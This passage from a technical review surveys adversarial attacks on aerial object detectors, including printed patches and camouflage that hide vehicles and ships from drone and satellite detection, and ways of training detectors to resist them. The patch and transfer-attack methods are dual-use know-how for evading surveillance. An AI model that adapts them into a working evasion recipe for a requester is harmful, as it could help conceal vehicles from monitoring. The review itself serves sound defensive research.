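ReDet ranked first among the eleven detectors on both benchmarks. The other ten kept between 52% and 55% of their clean scores on DOTA-C. ReDet also did best in all four categories of corruption. Its lead over RoI Transformer was largest on weather corruptions, at 11 percentage points. He et al. conclude that rotation-invariant modelling improves robustness.

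Their backbone tests make that conclusion less certain. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network about the same size as ResNet50, has no built-in rotation equivariance, yet it helped RoI Transformer more on DOTA-C than ReDet's design did. Training on randomly rotated images, another way to teach a detector about rotation, had little effect, raising RoI Transformer's DOTA-C score by 1.3 points and lowering Rotated RetinaNet's by 0.9. ReDet differs from RoI Transformer in its whole backbone as well as in how it aligns features, so its lead can't be credited to rotation invariance alone.

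ReDet does well against natural corruption, such as noise and clouds, and against perturbations computed on Oriented R-CNN, neither of which is designed to exploit its weaknesses. It loses nearly all of its advantage when the attacker uses ReDet's own gradients. An unusual backbone may still help a defender whose attackers have no access to the model or a similar one, but that benefit would shrink if attackers added an equivariant detector to their surrogates.

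Experiments on image classifiers also give mixed results on equivariance. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared equivariant and ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, attacks that slightly rotate the image succeeded 52% of the time against the equivariant network and 78% against the ordinary one. They found no significant benefit against pixel perturbations, but those attacks almost always succeeded against nearly every network, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

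Seven years later, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers made classifiers more robust to the fast gradient sign method and to PGD, without adversarial training. Their theory gives this result only limited support, because it shows that the gradient has the same size for every rotated copy of an image, not that the gradient is small. They also note that equivariant networks remain vulnerable to perturbations that don't resemble a rotation or rescaling of the image, which are the kind PGD usually finds.

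A cleaner test of ReDet would train RoI Transformer once with the standard backbone and once with the equivariant one, then attack each version using its own gradients, a fixed epsilon and many targets per object. A second equivariant detector could then serve as the surrogate for attacks on ReDet. If its perturbations hurt ReDet as badly as Oriented R-CNN's hurt Gliding Vertex, ReDet's resistance to transfer would come from being unlike the other detectors.

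### Attacks since 2025

No whole-image attack aimed specifically at rotated-box detectors appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so the LGP and FFA results describe older detectors. Newer work addresses other tasks, such as object recognition in remote-sensing images (*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, 2025).

The closest recent attack comes from *AdvYOLO* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind the 2024 attack on the aspect ratio of horizontal boxes. Its surrogate combines the convolutional blocks of three generations of YOLO detectors, so one network provides gradients that would otherwise require several. To keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, the attack accumulates gradients from step to step and smooths them so that they depend less on an object's exact position.

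Dai and colleagues report a transfer rate of 67.5% on the aerial dataset NWPU VHR-10 and 90.7% on the ship dataset HRSC2016 across seven YOLO models, up to YOLOv12. HRSC2016 has rotated labels, but the attack has no angle objective, so the result provides little evidence about rotated boxes.

The new attack's loss covers the many boxes that a detector predicts around each object, instead of one box per object. This idea should carry over, as LGP's tests on RoI Transformer also suggest. The new attack is also fast, at 0.64 seconds per image, while LGP took 6 seconds on Oriented R-CNN and 28 on S2A-Net with older hardware. This difference matters to defenders as well, because adversarial training has to generate new attacks throughout training.

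## Adversarial patches and the heading of the object

A printed patch lies in the scene, so the attacker doesn't control how it appears in the image. Its orientation in the image depends on which way the vehicle or ship is facing and which side the camera approaches from. Most published patch tests on overhead detectors use horizontal boxes, and most target cars.

### Why a patch has a direction

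Optimised patches are irregular coloured patterns, so turning one by 90 degrees gives the network a different input. *MVPatch* (2023), which tested patches that hide people from ground-level cameras, found that attack success fell as the patch rotated. People in street photographs are mostly upright, but a car seen from above can point in any direction, so a patch attached to it can appear at any angle.

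Let *ψ* be the object's heading in the image and *c* the angle at which the patch sits on the object. The patch then appears in the image at the angle

$$\varphi=\psi+c.$$

When a car turns a corner or a drone approaches from another direction, *ψ* and *φ* change but *c* stays the same. A digital test that pastes every patch parallel to the image edges instead keeps *φ* at 0, so *c* differs from car to car.

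Training patches with random rotations helps if the range is wide enough. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way to allow for imprecise placement. That range covers only 40 of 360 degrees, or one ninth of objects if their headings are evenly spread. They tested on a car park and on a street filmed from a building. Most cars there probably pointed in a few directions, so the narrow range may have mattered little.

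Making a patch work for more headings probably weakens it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked a segmentation model, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes. Patches optimised separately for each of the 24 test images always succeeded, while a single patch for all the images succeeded on 58% of them. The single patch also had to work on different vehicles and at different altitudes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of heading.

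### The Direction-Guided Attack

Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with the Direction-Guided Attack (DGA), which targets vehicle detectors. They write that earlier methods assumed a fixed alignment between the patch and the camera's coordinate system, which amounts to holding *φ* constant. DGA instead holds *c* constant by using affine transformations, including rotation and scaling, to keep the patch at a set angle to each car, so the patch turns with the car as it would on a road.

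Fixing *c* gives the optimiser fewer cases to cover, because only the car's heading varies. If the patch rotated independently of the car, the pattern would have to work for every combination of two angles. The pattern must still work at every heading, because an ordinary convolutional network doesn't respond identically to rotated copies of the same car.

DGA's loss has three terms, which lower the detection confidence, keep the colours printable and smooth the pattern. DGA uses the car's true heading to align the patch, but none of the loss terms involves the predicted angle, so the patch isn't optimised to make the detector predict a false heading.

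Aligning a patch consistently requires labels that distinguish a car's front from its back. Labels with the usual 180-degree range don't, so some patches would end up backwards. Zhou and colleagues built a dataset, SJTU-4K, with rotated boxes and 360-degree headings. They flew a drone over 20 campus scenes at nine heights from 20 to 120 metres, varying the camera's pitch and direction. The image tiles contain 57,172 cars for training and 19,969 for testing.

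Zhou and colleagues also ran physical tests, scaled down and at full size, and describe DGA's performance as superior. Their project page gives no success rates or detector names, so it supports their account of the problem but doesn't show how much alignment helps. The rotated labels alone don't show that the attacked detectors predict rotated boxes.

Some earlier work took the object's direction into account. *CBA* (2023) surrounds an aircraft with an aircraft-shaped pattern and uses a rotated-box detector to find the aircraft's orientation, which helps the attacker fit the pattern to the aircraft.

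A patch aligned with the object may be more effective against some rotated-box detectors than against horizontal ones. In the tilted feature grid of a detector such as Oriented R-CNN, a patch fixed to a car should look similar at every heading, apart from a possible half turn, so it has to work in fewer orientations. The effect should be strongest in ReDet, which is rotation-equivariant. Comparing attack success at each heading between a rotated-box detector and a horizontal one with the same backbone would test this.

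*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) replaces the flat patch with a pattern that covers the whole vehicle and so stays visible from more sides. Compared with earlier methods, this camouflage lowered average precision by a further 18.4% on average across several black-box detectors. *ColorFD* (2026) is a patch attack for attackers without access to the detector's internals.

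### Ship patches on HRSC2016

Ships are the most informative target for an angle attack because even a small angle error can make a detector miss them. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked three sizes of YOLOv5 trained on HRSC2016, which has both horizontal and rotated labels. The standard YOLOv5 predicts horizontal boxes, and they describe no angle output, so the results almost certainly concern horizontal boxes.

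| Detector (2025 tests, horizontal boxes) | AP, no patch | AP, random patch | AP, adversarial patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 99.0 | 92.7 | 38.5 | 54.1% |
| YOLOv5-S | 99.0 | 88.3 | 38.5 | 49.3% |
| YOLOv5-N | 99.0 | 88.8 | 30.9 | 58.0% |

Random patches succeeded only 7% to 11% of the time, so most of the damage comes from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the ship. The paper's text gives different clean average precisions for the same detectors, 94.8 to 96.9, but this discrepancy is small compared with the drop of about 60 points.

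The new part of the method is varying brightness, blur and weather on the ships but not the background during patch training. Compared with no such variation, this raised the success rate on YOLOv5-M from 42.0% to 54.1% but made almost no difference on the two smaller models. A patch trained on YOLOv5-M also succeeded 38.3% of the time on YOLOv5-S.

Liu, Ding and colleagues rotate the patch during training to imitate different viewing angles, but they don't report success by heading. They also scale the patch to fit the ship's bounding box, which could make the result depend on heading in an unrealistic way. If the patch takes up a fixed share of a horizontal box, a ship seven times as long as it is wide gets a patch 4.6 times as large at 45 degrees as when it lies parallel to the image edge, whereas a printed patch stays the same size when the ship turns. Sizing the patch from the dataset's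 rotated labels would remove this problem.

### Cars at three altitudes

*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a drone dataset for studying patch attacks on vehicles. Its 6,284 images contain 90,886 vehicles, photographed from almost directly above at 50, 70 and 90 metres. Every vehicle has a horizontal box, a rotated box and a pixel mask. The attacks target Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv8, whose standard versions predict horizontal boxes.

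The table shows mAP50 when each detector faces a patch computed with its own gradients.

| Detector (2024 tests, horizontal boxes) | Clean, all altitudes | Patch at 50 m | Patch at 70 m | Patch at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.5 | 17.5 | 29.0 | 51.1 |
| DETR | 92.6 | 50.7 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.8 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |

No attack worked well at all three altitudes. All three patches were weakest at 90 metres, although the one for YOLOv8 did the most damage at 70 metres. Patches of random noise had little effect, and each detector's average stayed above 91.

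Loss of detail probably made the patches weaker at 90 metres than at 50. Sun, Guo and colleagues reduced the patch from 2,500 pixels to 900 for the higher altitude. It still covered at least as large a share of each car, because its width fell to 60% of the original while the cars' apparent length fell to about 56%. Shrestha and colleagues also found a steep decline with altitude when they attacked a segmentation model. In near-vertical views, their success rate fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

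DETR is less robust than its row in the table suggests. At 50 metres, the patch computed on YOLOv8 lowered DETR's mAP50 to 31.3, compared with 50.7 under the patch computed on DETR itself. As with Gliding Vertex in the whole-image tests, the white-box attack did not find the strongest perturbation.

*EVD4UAV* doesn't use its rotated labels to study heading. The attack places the patch at the centre of each vehicle, the paper doesn't mention rotating the patch to match the vehicle, and the scores combine all headings. Researchers could use the same labels to test rotated-box detectors and report results by heading as well as by altitude.

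### From digital tests to printed patches

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) compares patches on a car's roof with patterned strips around the car. Both target a YOLOv3 detector that predicts horizontal boxes. The main measure is the drop in objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

Woo and Lee's digital results are new, but they credit the physical results to Du and colleagues, who published the same values in 2021. The 2026 comparison therefore sets new digital patches against older printed ones. Du and colleagues had tested their designs both ways, which gives a more direct comparison:

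| Scene and patch position (2021 tests, horizontal boxes) | Objectness lost, digital | Objectness lost, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25–79% |

The ranges cover different cars and conditions. The digital and printed figures are also calculated slightly differently because the printed tests compare average scores from separate videos with and without the patch. Even so, the roof patches in the street worked about as well in print as they did digitally, while the strips around the car lost much of their effect when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that small shifts in viewpoint and placement disturb the strips' position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

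They conclude that strips around the car work best in digital tests and roof patches work best in physical ones. But measured by mAP, the roof patch also does more damage in the digital test, lowering the clean score of 56.2 to 6.0, while the strips lower it to 7.5. They also find that simulating weather doesn't help patch training. This holds for objectness, but the patches trained with weather effects gave a lower mAP in all six comparisons.

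Much of the drop in mAP in this study comes from simply covering the roof. A random pattern there lowers mAP to 20.0, a drop nearly three-quarters as large as the one the optimised patch causes. In the ship results, by contrast, random patches had little effect.

Shrestha and colleagues control for this effect by comparing each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. They also restrict the colours to those that a particular printer can reproduce. In simulated aerial images, the optimised decals made four horizontal-box detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found. The ordinary decals made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%, and the optimised pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

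These results look far weaker than those of Du and colleagues, but Du and colleagues optimised their patches for the same street or car park in which they tested them, while Shrestha and colleagues tested one decal on vehicles that weren't used to optimise it. A large drop in objectness also doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car. ARMOR probably tests its patch defence on the same street images, since the counts match exactly, so the patches in that test may also have been optimised for the scene.

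Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals on die-cast vehicles. None of the 21 attacks succeeded, so the success rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence. The sample is too small to show whether printing weakened the decals, and model vehicles photographed at close range are only a rough substitute for real ones seen from a drone.

### Angle errors on objects that are still detected

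No published patch study appears to have measured the angle error of objects that a rotated-box detector still finds. Sun and colleagues' box-drifting loss targets the position of horizontal boxes, and the other attacks mainly lower confidence or class scores. In the 2026 decal tests, most boxes survived with slightly lower confidence, but they were horizontal boxes, which have no angle to measure. Shrestha and colleagues rendered vehicles from eight directions, 45 degrees apart, but don't report attack success for each direction.

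The usual scores are poor substitutes for measuring the angle. mAP50 can miss large rotations of a car's box, and a success rate based on rotated IoU doesn't distinguish a ship the detector fails to detect from one it reports with high confidence at the wrong angle.

A suitable measure of angle error exists outside the attack literature. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026) uses AngleGap, the average angle difference between predicted and true boxes among detections that count as correct at an IoU of 0.50. In a patch test, that threshold would exclude the long ships with the largest angle errors, but matching boxes by their centres would keep them in the average.

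The test should also compare the same objects with and without the patch. If the patch makes the detector miss the objects whose angles were hardest to predict, the average angle error among the objects it still detects could fall even though the patch has rotated some of their boxes.

Such a test could also show whether a patch rotates predicted boxes unintentionally. A rectangular patch placed at an angle to the car adds straight edges that don't line up with it, which might pull the predicted angle towards them. A patch aligned with the car, as in DGA, shouldn't have this effect. Testing a plain patch at the same angle as the misaligned one would separate the effect of the edges from that of the adversarial pattern.

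## How adversarial training is adapted to rotated boxes

In adversarial training, the attack changes an image's pixels to raise a loss, but a detector has several losses. The class loss measures whether the labels are right, and the box loss measures how well the boxes fit, including their angle in a rotated-box detector. These losses all depend on the same backbone, so a pixel change that raises one usually affects the others and can lower them.

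Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, studied the conflict between the class and box losses in SSD, a one-stage detector with horizontal boxes. One-step attacks on either loss made both the classes and the boxes less accurate, but the two losses' gradients differed in size and often pointed in different directions. Where the gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, an attack on the summed loss changes that pixel in the direction that raises the loss with the larger gradient and lowers the other.

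### Keeping the more damaging perturbation

Zhang and Wang therefore attack the two losses separately. For each training image, their algorithm does the following:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Take one gradient-sign step of size epsilon that raises the class loss.
3. From the same start, take one such step that raises the box loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and keep the image with the higher one.
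5. Update the network's weights on that image.

They tested the method on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 classes, at an epsilon of 8.

| Loss attacked in training (2019, SSD, horizontal boxes) | Clean mAP50 | Under class attack | Under box attack | Under DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| class | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| box | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
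| sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| the more damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Attacking the summed loss gave the lowest clean accuracy of the four robust detectors, and keeping the more damaging perturbation gave the best overall robustness. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking the class loss alone, and likewise kept the more damaging perturbation.

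Under box attacks, the detector trained on box attacks scored lower (26.5) than the one trained on class attacks (32.2). Training on angle perturbations may likewise not be the best way to make angle predictions robust.

### Balancing objects and classes

An image usually contains several objects, and one of them can dominate the loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, cap each object's losses and then average them within each class before averaging over the classes:

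$$L=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac1{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left[\min(\ell_{cls,j},\beta)+\min(\ell_{box,j},\beta)\right]$$

Here *C* is the number of classes in the image, *n_c* is the number of the detector's reference boxes that match objects of class *c*, and the cap *β* is 6. Once a loss exceeds the cap, its gradient is zero, so the attack stops targeting objects the detector already gets wrong and targets only the rest.

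The gains over Zhang and Wang's method were small. On COCO with SSD and horizontal boxes, mAP50 rose from 13.0 to 14.2 under the class attack and from 13.4 to 15.5 under the box attack, while clean mAP50 fell from 24.2 to 23.7. On Pascal VOC, where most photographs contain few classes, capping the losses worked slightly better without averaging them by class.

Averaging by class could matter more for aerial images. If a tile contains 200 parked cars and one bridge, each with one matching reference box, the bridge accounts for about 0.5% of an ordinary average but half of the class-aware one. The bridge is also much more vulnerable to angle errors than the cars.

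### Different filters for clean and attacked images

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, found that continuing to train a robust SSD on clean images raised its loss on most attacked images, and that training it on attacked images raised its loss on most clean ones.

Their detector, RobustDet, uses different filters for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, examines the input and outputs weights *πᵢ*, which mix several sets of convolution filters *θᵢ* into the set that the detector uses:

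$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\theta_i$$

An extra loss pushes apart the discriminator's outputs for clean and attacked images. On Pascal VOC, Dong and colleagues reported a clean mAP50 of 75.4, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD. The mAP50 was 41.5 under the class attack and 45.2 under the box attack.

These robustness figures dropped when Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested the released model in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, keeping epsilon at 8 but reducing the PGD step size from 8 to 2. RobustDet fell to 0.7 under the class attack and 3.9 under the box attack, slightly below an undefended SSD. Li, Chen and Hu found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small steps could bypass it.

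### Starting from a robust backbone

Most of the apparent difference between the other methods disappeared in the same retest. Li, Chen and Hu also trained Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that predicts horizontal boxes, both with an ordinary backbone and with one already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. The table gives AP50, their name for mAP50, at an epsilon of 8.

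| Training method (2023, Faster R-CNN, horizontal boxes) | Backbone | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the total loss | ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Zhang and Wang | ordinary | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | ordinary | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Attack on the total loss | robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Zhang and Wang | robust | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
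| Chen and colleagues | robust | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

With either backbone, the choice of training attack changes each score by less than 2 points. The robust backbone raises every score by about 10 points or more. Part of this gain comes from other changes to the training, but swapping only the backbone still raised accuracy under the class attack from 19.0 to 29.0. The losses do conflict, but this seems to matter much less than it appeared to in the 2019 results. A more complicated method for rotated boxes should therefore have to outperform training with a plain attack on the total loss, starting from the same backbone.

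The backbone can easily lose its robustness during training. With the AdamW optimiser and the full learning rate, the detector with the robust backbone scored only 21.2 under the class attack. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised the score to 32.2, and freezing the backbone gave 30.0.

Attacks can still make a robustly trained detector's boxes much less accurate. On COCO at an epsilon of 4, the box attack lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 by 18%, from 49.3 to 40.5, and its AP75 by 46%, from 31.6 to 17.0. An angle attack on a rotated-box detector should also reduce AP more at the stricter IoU threshold, so reporting only mAP50 could overstate the benefit of robust training. Accuracy was also low on small objects, which are common in aerial images. Under the class attack, the three detector types with a ResNet-50 backbone had a small-object AP of only 5 to 6, averaged over IoU thresholds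 from 0.50 to 0.95.

Oriented R-CNN normally uses the standard ResNet-50, so it could start from the same published robust weights. ReDet's rotation-equivariant ResNet-50 would need its own adversarial pre-training, which Li, Chen and Hu estimate takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training. Robustness on ImageNet classification also doesn't necessarily carry over to detection, as *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found when comparing backbones pre-trained without labels.

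### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods also address printed patches. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains horizontal-box detectors on both patches and faint noise over the whole image. It places a square patch at random inside about half of the labelled boxes, divides each patch into 64 parts and perturbs only the half of those parts with the largest gradients. The patches can change pixel values by up to 64, and the noise can change them by up to 4.

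The experiments tested Faster R-CNN on photographs of people. Against a common printed-patch attack, the undefended detector scored 37.3, a detector trained only on whole-image noise scored 56.1, and the proposed detector scored 77.6. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4, no better than the undefended detector, so the noise is essential.

Two details of this method would need changing for rotated boxes. Li, Zhu and colleagues randomise the patch's position because a patch at a fixed place in the box could reveal the box's location to the network. A patch aligned with a ship could similarly reveal the ship's angle, so training patches should also appear at random angles to the object. The patch's size would also need changing, because its side is 28% of the box's diagonal. For a ship eight times as long as it is wide, the patch would be 2.3 times the ship's width, and most of it would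 lie on the water.

The same kind of leak could affect *ARMOR*, which masks the background using the labelled boxes and places random rather than optimised patches on objects. Rotated labels would allow tighter masks, but the mask edges would reveal the angle the network is supposed to predict.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained new patches against YOLOv10 and then trained the detector on them. Patches from later rounds also worked better against other detectors, and adversarial training alone did not make YOLOv10 robust enough. A single round of training on one set of patches is therefore a weak defence.

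In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) limit how much each layer's output can change when its input changes, and combine these limits with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training on an SSD with horizontal boxes. Adding the limits made the detector slightly weaker against the two attacks used in training but stronger against four others. For example, mAP50 rose from 15.1 to 20.3 under DAG and from 38.4 to 53.7 under an attack that changes labels. The attack budget caps the total squared change to the image, so these scores aren't comparable with those at an epsilon of 8.

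Removing batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features, was a simpler change and had a larger effect on clean images. It raised the clean mAP50 of Zhang and Wang's method from 46.6 to 64.1 and its score under the class attack from 7.5 to 16.8. Lébé and colleagues limit the class output but not the box output, so their design would leave a predicted angle unconstrained.

### One training step for a rotated-box detector

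No published method appears to include an angle perturbation in adversarial training. The following step is an untested construction that extends Zhang and Wang's rule from two perturbations to three and borrows the caps and class averages of Chen and colleagues. The detector starts from a robust backbone. For a tile *x* with true boxes *y*:

1. Match the detector's reference or candidate boxes to the true boxes on the clean tile.
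2. Define three objectives. *J_cls* is the class loss, *J_loc* is the loss on centre, width and height, and *J_ang* depends only on the angle.
3. For each objective *J_m*, start from a random perturbation *δ_m* within the budget and take *k* PGD steps that raise *J_m*.

4. Score the three attacked tiles and keep the worst one, *m*\*.
5. Update the weights on that tile with learning rate *γ*:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\gamma\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi,\,x+\delta_{m^*},\,y)$$

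For the angle objective, let *Iᵢ* be the rotated IoU between a true box and a copy of it turned to the predicted angle. Then

$$J_{ang}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(1-I_i,\;0.6)$$

rises as the *N* matched boxes turn away from their objects and stops rising for a box once its IoU falls below 0.4. A cap of 6 on the angle loss would do nothing, because a plain angle loss reaches only about 2.6 even across the boundary and a compressed KLD loss never exceeds 1. Detectors that encode the angle as classes need an objective on the bin scores instead.

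Step 4 is difficult because Zhang and Wang choose the perturbation by total loss, and a plain angle loss is tiny even for errors that matter. Turning an 8:1 ship's box by 10 degrees makes it fail at mAP50 but adds only 0.015 to the loss. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 is harmless but adds 0.022, so with equal loss weights the rule would select the class perturbation. With a compressed KLD loss, the same 10-degree turn adds 0.40, as much as lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.60. The rule would therefore select quite different perturbations for training two detectors just because their angle losses differ. Some two-stage detectors also rescale the box offsets, which further changes the balance between class and box losses.

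A fairer score would divide the rise in each objective by its recent average rise *R_m*:

$$s_m=\frac{J_m(x+\delta_m)-J_m(x)}{R_m}$$

Each perturbation should then be selected fairly often. Using the three objectives in turn, one per batch, would avoid the selection step and take less computation. Both options could focus training too much on the angle if attackers can erase detections more easily through the class scores. However, in the 2023 PGD tests on Oriented R-CNN, attacking the boxes did more damage than attacking the classes at an epsilon of 8, so training mainly on class perturbations would be risky too.

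### How the angle loss can misdirect training

The angle boundary causes problems in both the attack and the weight update. With a plain angle loss, a nearly correct box on the wrong side of the boundary has a higher loss than a box at right angles to the ship. A rule that selects tiles by that loss could therefore keep a tile on which the predicted angle is almost right.

When the predicted angle and its label fall on opposite sides of the angle boundary, the weight update pushes the box to turn the long way round. If the box is 2 degrees off, the gradient is 29 times as large as for a 2-degree error that doesn't cross the boundary. This also happens in clean training, but attacked images could make it more common. A network trained on labels from both sides of the boundary needs a steep change in its output there, so a small perturbation may be enough to move a prediction across.

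If headings are evenly spread, one object in 18 lies within 5 degrees of the boundary. Under the le90 convention, nearly every car lies that close in a tile of a car park where all the cars point up the image. Using *J_ang* removes the jump from the attack, but the weight update still uses the detector's own loss. The detector therefore also needs a training loss without the jump, such as one based on cosines or Gaussians.

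Gaussian losses introduce their own imbalance. With the KLD loss, a long ship has a much larger angle gradient than a car, and a square box has none. This suits mAP50, but it means that robust training with the KLD loss can't directly protect the angle of an aircraft with a square box. If the aircraft's heading matters, the detector needs a separate angle loss, preferably one that excludes storage tanks and other round objects.

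The imbalance between the ship's loss and the car's probably affects the weight update more than the attack. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that affects only the car's loss gets a full-sized step however small that loss is. The ship dominates only at pixels that affect both losses. The weight update adds the two gradients at their actual sizes, so the ship has more influence on every weight they share.

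### Misaligned features and changing labels

In a two-stage detector, an angle error in the first stage can carry over to the second, which takes its features from inside the misaligned candidate box. Detectors usually treat the candidate's coordinates as constants when computing the second stage's gradient. An attack on the second stage alone therefore does not account for how changes to the pixels rotate the candidate, and training against it could leave the detector vulnerable to such rotations. A stronger attack raises the losses of both stages and recomputes the candidates after every step.

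ReDet uses the candidate's angle to set the sampling position and, according to *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, to interpolate between features for different orientations so that they align with the object. A wrong angle would disturb both the sampling position and this alignment, but training on misaligned candidates could teach the second stage to correct them.

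The effect of adversarial training on rotated boxes depends on how training assigns labels. The second stage of a detector typically treats a candidate as an object only if its rotated IoU with a true box is at least 0.5. If an attack rotates the candidate for an 8:1 ship by more than 9.6 degrees, the candidate is relabeled as background. It then has no angle loss, so the attack loses its gradient as soon as it succeeds. Worse, the update trains the detector to classify a ship as background.

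Keeping the matches from the clean tile, as in step 1, avoids this. The training code can track each candidate by the anchor that produced it and keep the label as long as the candidate's centre stays inside the true box. Once the centre is outside, the candidate may contain so little of the ship that the background label is correct. Many two-stage detectors also add the true boxes to the candidates during training, so every ship keeps at least one correctly aligned example.

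Labels don't change in one-stage detectors with fixed anchors, but long objects match few anchors. A horizontal anchor with an aspect ratio of at most 2:1 has an IoU below 0.4 with an 8:1 ship at any heading. Such detectors usually fall back on the best-fitting anchor, so a long ship may provide an angle gradient at only one position, while a car provides one at several. Averaging by class partly corrects this by dividing each class's loss by its own number of matches.

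### What the training costs

An attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient, so it costs about as much as an ordinary training step. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. With *c* candidate perturbations, *k* attack steps for each and a final comparison that needs only forward passes, the cost relative to ordinary training is about

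$$ck+\frac{c}{3}+1.$$

With a single perturbation there is nothing to compare, so the middle term does not apply. The figures below are estimates from this formula, except for the last row, which counts one forward and two backward passes.

| Training scheme | Perturbations | Attack steps | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang's algorithm | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
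| Class, location and angle, one step each | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| One objective per batch, in turn | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Class, location and angle, ten steps each | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Free training, objectives in turn | 1 | 1 per pass | 1.7 |

These factors add more computation when images are tiled. A 4,000 by 4,000 pixel image, cut into 1,024-pixel tiles with a 200-pixel overlap, gives 25 tiles. One pass through that image takes 25 ordinary training steps, or the equivalent of 800 if training uses three ten-step perturbations. Each tile also has nearly 12 times as many pixels as the 300 by 300 images on which Zhang and Wang, Chen and colleagues, and others trained SSD.

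Free adversarial training avoids most of this computation by reusing gradients. It trains on each batch several times, updating both the weights and the perturbation after each pass. The number of epochs falls by the same factor, so the total number of passes stays the same. When Li, Chen and Hu repeated each batch four times, Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 under the class attack and 51.8 under the box attack. Full ten-step PGD training gave 32.4 and 51.3 with about ten times the computation. With two repeats, clean accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but the score under the class attack fell to 25.7.

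Free training doesn't fit well with keeping the worst of three perturbations, because each pass would have to maintain and compare all three. It fits better with taking the class, location and angle objectives in turn. This still needs two backward passes per update, one for the attack objective and one for the full training loss, as in the fast version by Chen and colleagues. They count 23 passes per update for a ten-step version of Zhang and Wang's method, but measured a speed-up of only 3.2 times with their fast version.

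Adversarial training takes less compute on tiles without objects. These tiles have no box or angle loss for the location and angle attacks to increase, so only the class perturbation is worth computing.

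## What robust training has achieved on aerial datasets

We know of no published test of adversarial training on a detector confirmed to predict rotated boxes, whether on DOTA, DIOR-R, HRSC2016 or radar images of ships. Li, Zhu and colleagues note that most work on adversarial training deals with classifiers and faint perturbations over the whole image. The closest evidence comes from horizontal-box detectors trained on aerial images, and from a few papers whose abstracts don't specify the box type.

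### Ships, aircraft and vehicles under PGD

The most direct results come from a 2023 study of SSD, with its usual horizontal boxes, trained on HRSC2016, UCAS-AOD and DIOR. The study's design extends RobustDet, which uses different filters for clean and attacked images. RobustDet reweights whole sets of filters, and the new design also reweights input channels, output channels and positions within each filter. It has 41.6 million trainable parameters, compared with RobustDet's 114.7 million.

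The design also has a decoder that reconstructs the clean image from the detector's features. An extra loss penalises differences between the predictions for the reconstructed and original images. Like Zhang and Wang's method, this one keeps whichever attack gives the higher loss for each training image.

The tests on HRSC2016 used 20 PGD steps and an epsilon of 8. CWA is the class-aware attack that Chen and colleagues developed for their training method.

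| Attack on HRSC2016 (2023, SSD, horizontal boxes) | RobustDet, mAP50 | Reconstruction detector, mAP50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.0 | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| PGD on the class loss | 10.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
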